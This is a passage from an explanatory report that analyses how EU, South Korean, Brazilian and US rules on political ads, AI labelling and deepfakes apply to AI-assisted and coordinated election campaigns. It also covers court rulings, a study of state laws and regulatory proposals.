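|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and ad publishers | EU regulation on political advertising | Label political ads and name who paid | Full application since October 2025 |
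| AI providers | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Put machine-readable marks on AI output | Since August 2026; since December 2, 2026 for older systems |
| Organizations and professionals using AI | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Tell people about deepfakes and some AI-written text | Since August 2026 |
| Large platforms | EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks to elections | In force |
| Anyone | South Korea's election law; US state laws | Avoid or label deepfakes before a vote | South Korea's since January 2024; 26 US states by the end of 2025, with California's struck down |

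### Sponsors

The European Union's regulation on political advertising requires publishers to label each political ad, name its sponsor and state whether the sponsor targeted it at particular groups. Sponsors must declare truthfully that an ad is political, and national authorities can fine those who break the rules. The regulation has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission.

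These duties cover advertising that somebody normally pays for, but not opinions that people express in a personal capacity. An unpaid post on a social network is also exempt, unless a third party rewarded the user for it, even with a benefit in kind. The duties therefore apply to a party that pays fifty influencers to attack a rival's tax plan, but not to the retired teacher with the song about the finance minister. Paid political influencers are covered, so Euronews (2025) was too broad in reporting that political influencers fall outside the rules. It is less clear how the rules would treat the AfD's offer of signed T-shirts to three supporters a week, since most of those who posted would have received only a chance of winning.

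The Facebook page that two Dutch members of parliament secretly ran shows a larger gap in the EU's political advertising regulation. The regulation took full effect 19 days before the Dutch election, but its duty to name a sponsor would not have covered the page's posts if nobody paid to promote them. In that case, the two politicians could have stayed hidden without breaking this rule, even though transparency rules are meant to expose organizers like them.

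Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU shortly before the rules applied, but Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) found that such ads continued in Hungary under other descriptions. Three new Facebook pages, which posed as lifestyle, infotainment or regional news outlets, ran 1,257 ads promoting videos of the justice minister, who was standing for parliament. Only 45 were classified as political. Another page, called "Not Our War", published only AI-generated videos designed to stir up fear of war. It had a few hundred followers, but several of its videos reached hundreds of thousands of people through paid promotion. From February, its ads targeted five municipalities in the minister's constituency. Meta removed 15 of the page's 129 ads, reportedly for violent imagery. None of the ads disclosed the use of AI.

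Nobody has publicly identified the page's operator, so its link to the governing party is unproven. An authority with investigative powers might have settled the question, but by January 2026 Hungary had not designated one to enforce the regulation. Liberties, a civil liberties group, also points out that the planned EU archive of online political ads will record ads bought from platforms. The archive will have no entry when a party pays an influencer directly.

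### AI providers and professional users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as amended, puts separate duties on providers and deployers (European Commission, *Article 50*). A deployer is an organization or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity.

The EU AI Act requires providers to make their systems' output detectable as AI-generated through machine-readable marks. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until December 2. This is the part of the Act that covers crowd-sourced content, because the mark depends on the tool rather than the user. A student's poster and a ministry's fake photograph should both carry one. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum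 fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

Viewers can't see a machine-readable mark unless a platform reads it and displays a label, and an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms stripped most of the marks. The Act does not hold platforms responsible for marks on content that others made. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks but does not require it. The guidelines also exempt free and open-source components that are not complete AI systems, such as a model published by itself. The man who runs forty invented voters from his laptop could use such a model, and no one would have had to mark its output.

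Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. A deepfake need not be intended to deceive. A realistic AI video of a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but an AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. If a deepfake is part of an evidently satirical work, the deployer must still disclose it but may do so in a way that doesn't interfere with the audience's enjoyment.

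For crowds, the exclusion of personal use matters more than the rule on satire. The guidelines give making deepfakes in a personal capacity and sharing them on social media as an example of use outside the Act. Under the EU rules, a private satirist who made the picture of Donald Trump with Black men on a front porch would have been exempt, and even a professional one would not have had to anticipate reposts beyond the expected audience. The person who added the false caption had not generated the picture and so would not have been a deployer. The picture could therefore have deceived over a million people without anyone breaking the disclosure rule. Mark Kaye, the radio host who made the party picture with his team, would probably have been a deployer, because his broadcasting is professional.

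### The editorial-review exception

Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-written if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

*Puppets or partners?* argues that this exception lets cyborg propaganda escape, since a campaign could have people glance at each AI draft before it goes out. The later guidelines make that much harder. Reviewers must have relevant knowledge, deliberately examine the substance of the text, and at least check the facts; cursory approval does not count. Whoever takes editorial responsibility must also make their identity and contact details easy to find. A supporter who taps "approve" on a phone would not meet these conditions. The campaign also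 could not easily claim that its supporters were acting privately, because a professional deployer's duties cover people who use AI on its behalf.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A European Commission communication (2026) approved their content in July, but they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. Even under a strict reading, a campaign could comply fully by labeling 5,000 posts "written with AI" while hiding its role in them.

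### Platforms

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to take reasonable measures against them. The measures it lists include prominently marking realistic fake images, audio and video. Unlike the AI Act, this measure covers fakes made with any tool, whether or not the person who posted them was a professional. Platforms therefore have to consider the risk from a false picture of a stained ballot whether it came from a ministry or a worried voter.

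This breadth makes the law less precise. The platform chooses its measures, and a regulator has to show that they were inadequate as a whole, which takes much longer than an election campaign. The European Commission opened its case against TikTok over the Romanian election in December 2024 and was still investigating more than a year later. The law is therefore unlikely to stop a fake during a campaign, though it can improve how a platform prepares for the next election.

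US law gives platforms much more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields them from liability for what their users post. In August 2025, a federal judge relied on it to strike down a California law that would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content.

### Individual speakers

South Korea's election law reaches individuals most directly. It bans anyone from making or spreading realistic AI-generated images, audio or video for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Outside that period such material must be labeled, but during it a label is no defense. A student who posts a realistic, clearly labeled video mocking the opposition leader in those 90 days could therefore be prosecuted if it counts as campaigning. A foreign content farm that posts an unlabeled fake breaks the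 same law, but the police would have far more trouble reaching its staff.

Before Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes intended to help or harm a candidate and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. A candidate who used a deepfake could lose their registration or office. That penalty suits campaigns better than anonymous supporters, who have no candidacy or office to lose. The court also made platforms liable if they failed to remove certain prohibited content promptly, so enforcement did not depend on finding each person who posted a fake.

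In the US, Texas and Minnesota had prohibited deceptive AI content about elections by the end of 2025, and 24 other states required disclosure, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. These laws generally apply to both the public and campaigns, and most take effect between 30 and 120 days before an election. Nearly all target "materially deceptive" content, which Oregon's law describes as giving a reasonable person a materially different impression than the unaltered original would.

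The penalties range from civil fines to prison, with a maximum of five years in Mississippi. Colorado's civil penalty better reflects the difference between a sponsor and a private citizen. It is at least 10% of what the violator paid to promote the deepfake, or at least $100 per violation if nobody paid. A committee that spends $200,000 on promotion would owe at least $20,000, and a student who spends nothing could owe $100. The United States has no national labeling law for AI in campaigns, although Representative Shontel Brown proposed one in October 2026.

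### The First Amendment rulings

The First Amendment's protection of speech is the main legal obstacle to state laws that apply to individuals. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI clone of her voice. After Elon Musk shared it, California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September he signed a law against deceptive election content, which Kohls challenged in court.

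Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, and in August 2025 he ruled that it violated the First Amendment. He accepted that deepfakes pose risks to elections but found the law far too broad because it could punish satire and criticism of politicians. He saw counterspeech as a less restrictive remedy. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

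Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, where a federal judge declined to block the state's ban in January 2025, partly because his videos were labeled as parody and the ban covers only material that a reasonable person would take for real. A ban limited to convincing fakes can therefore leave much satire legal. But a creator who can't predict how others will use a joke, as with the porch picture, may decide not to publish it. Creators in India had similar reasons for caution after police threatened a user over a parody video of a chief minister.

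### What the US state laws have changed

In a November 2026 study, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates use less AI when their state has a law about it. They ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the campaigns' text and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to classify images. The detectors flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples and 6.1% of 104,562 images.

The 6.1% figure for images is uncertain. On a test set of 340 images, half of them AI-made according to an earlier study's labels, the detector disagreed with the labels about a fifth of the time. The reported percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 images that were not AI-made, or 11%. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1% of campaign images even if no candidate had used AI. Its rate of false flags must therefore be lower on campaign images, but the study doesn't show how much lower.

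The researchers found almost no disclosure of AI-made content. They searched the text of thousands of candidates' websites and found one statement that the site contained AI-made content, without identifying which content. They also checked 505 X posts with images that the detector had flagged and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform. Some of those images were probably not AI-made and needed no disclosure, but this is unlikely to explain all 505 cases. Candidates also have a reason not to disclose AI use. In an experiment the study cites, voters who saw an AI disclosure rated the candidate as less authentic and less trustworthy.

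To estimate the effect of the laws, the researchers used a model that can be written as

AI use = s + y + β × L + other factors

where s is the usual level in the candidate's state, y is the level in that election year, and L is 1 if the state had a law in effect on election day and 0 otherwise. The other factors include party, funding and whether the candidate already held the office. β is then the difference associated with having a law.

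| Candidates | β | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Federal candidates were the only group that used measurably less AI under a state law. That result could be due to chance, since it is one of several comparisons and its uncertainty interval nearly reaches zero. According to the study, these differences don't show that the laws changed anyone's behavior. A simpler model in the same paper instead estimates about 15% more detectable AI in states that prohibit deceptive content than in states without a law.

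The data also don't reflect court rulings on the laws. The study dates California's law to January 1, 2024, although Governor Newsom signed it that September and Judge Mendez blocked most of it about two weeks later. The study therefore seems to count Californian candidates in November 2024 as regulated, even though they mostly weren't.

A bigger limitation is that the study measures all detectable AI use, while most of the laws restrict only deception. A candidate who lets ChatGPT draft a page on road repairs breaks no law against deepfakes, so total AI use could stay the same even if every deceptive fake disappeared. The study is good evidence that the laws have not made campaigns open about ordinary AI use, which most of them never required, but it provides little evidence about whether they deter forgeries.

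Gueorguieva and colleagues recommend that campaigns itemize their spending on AI and that platforms share information about AI content with election authorities and researchers. Spending reports could help with consultants and advertising, but of the 129 candidates in the study who reported paying for AI, only four had paid for tools that can make images or other graphics. Ordinary users do not file spending reports.

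### Three proposals for directed campaigns

*Puppets or partners?* describes a dilemma in regulating real people who post AI-written messages on a campaign's instructions. The state cannot legitimately restrict the content if the posts are protected speech, but if they are fraud, punishing the people who post them would require mass surveillance. Kunst and co-authors therefore aim their proposals at the companies that make the coordination possible. These vendors sell their apps openly and recruit users through app stores, which leaves a financial trail that covert botnets lack.

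The first proposal would make coordination apps register as political action committees, the American term for organizations that raise and spend money to influence elections. Operators would have to disclose who funds them and what they intend to do. An app would have to register if it met all three of these conditions:

1. It writes, substantially drafts or algorithmically selects what users post.
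2. It directs users from a center that decides the timing and targeting.
3. A political actor pays it to coordinate the posts.

The test adapts US rules on when an outside group's spending counts as coordinated with a campaign. An app that only schedules posts people wrote themselves would not meet the first condition, so it would not have to register. LogiVote, which sells AI-written comments to campaigns, would probably have to register in a country with this rule. The third condition is the easiest to evade, because a rich supporter could build an app and give it away without any political actor paying for it. The Moldovan network would also have gone unregistered, since its curators used Telegram and ChatGPT and did not want to deal with an election authority.

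The second proposal is to give independent researchers the platform data they need to find coordinated campaigns. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already provides for access to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request non-public data through an official portal. But platforms delay or refuse requests, and researchers must specify what they need without knowing what the platform holds. Kunst and co-authors want the law to guarantee access to at least the timing of posts, the connections between accounts, and groups of similar content. Researchers could use this data for the independent second check that reduces false accusations. The data would also reveal a great deal about people's political associations, so access would need strict limits even for approved researchers.

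The third proposal would set international standards requiring platforms to assess and reduce the amplification of synthetically coordinated content. Platforms whose recommendation systems promote such content regardless of signs of coordination would face fines. Platforms would also report what share of their most popular political content was synthetically coordinated, partly because this content could end up in future AI models' training data.

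### Objections and replies

The free-speech objection is that volunteers have a right to post a message they agree with, whoever wrote it. Kunst and co-authors reply that registration burdens the app's operators and funders and leaves users free to post. This answers the objection well for the first proposal, which requires disclosure without banning any message. It is a weaker answer for the third, because a platform that risks a fine for recommending coordinated posts has a reason to show fewer of the volunteers' posts too. They also argue that regulation need not wait for proof that these campaigns change minds, because the campaigns remove the obstacles that used to make hidden coordination detectable. This seems enough to justify registration, but a fine that could reduce the reach of lawful opinions needs stronger evidence of harm.

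It is hard to define what the first and third proposals should cover. Many apps combine scheduling, templates and AI drafting, and a union that sends members a suggested paragraph does some of what a coordination app does. The paper argues that election authorities can refine the test over time, as US regulators have done with their coordination rules since 2002. For amplification, it proposes requiring reports first and adding fines only after regulators and platforms agree on workable measures. This gradual approach is sensible because a fine based on an unreliable detector would punish platforms for recommending ordinary enthusiasts.

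The proposals also depend on where an organizer is. The paper compares how feasible each one is in three settings.

| Proposal | European Union | United States | Non-democratic states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register coordination apps | Needs new or reinterpreted law | Possible soon in individual states | Governments may run such campaigns themselves |
| Researcher access to data | Possible under existing law | Unlikely soon; no law requires it | Governments suppress independent research |
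| Standards on amplification | Possible under existing law | Unlikely soon; Section 230 and the First Amendment limit it | Only through pressure from abroad |

A government that uses directed campaigns at home or abroad will not register its own app. Kunst and co-authors concede this and propose international standards, which could hold platforms responsible for amplifying a campaign even when its organizer is out of reach. But the international forums they name, such as the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum, cannot impose fines. The EU's power over platforms is more practical, because a company that wants European users must follow European law wherever it is based. That could limit what a foreign campaign achieves in Europe, but it would not help voters in countries with too little market power to make a platform comply.
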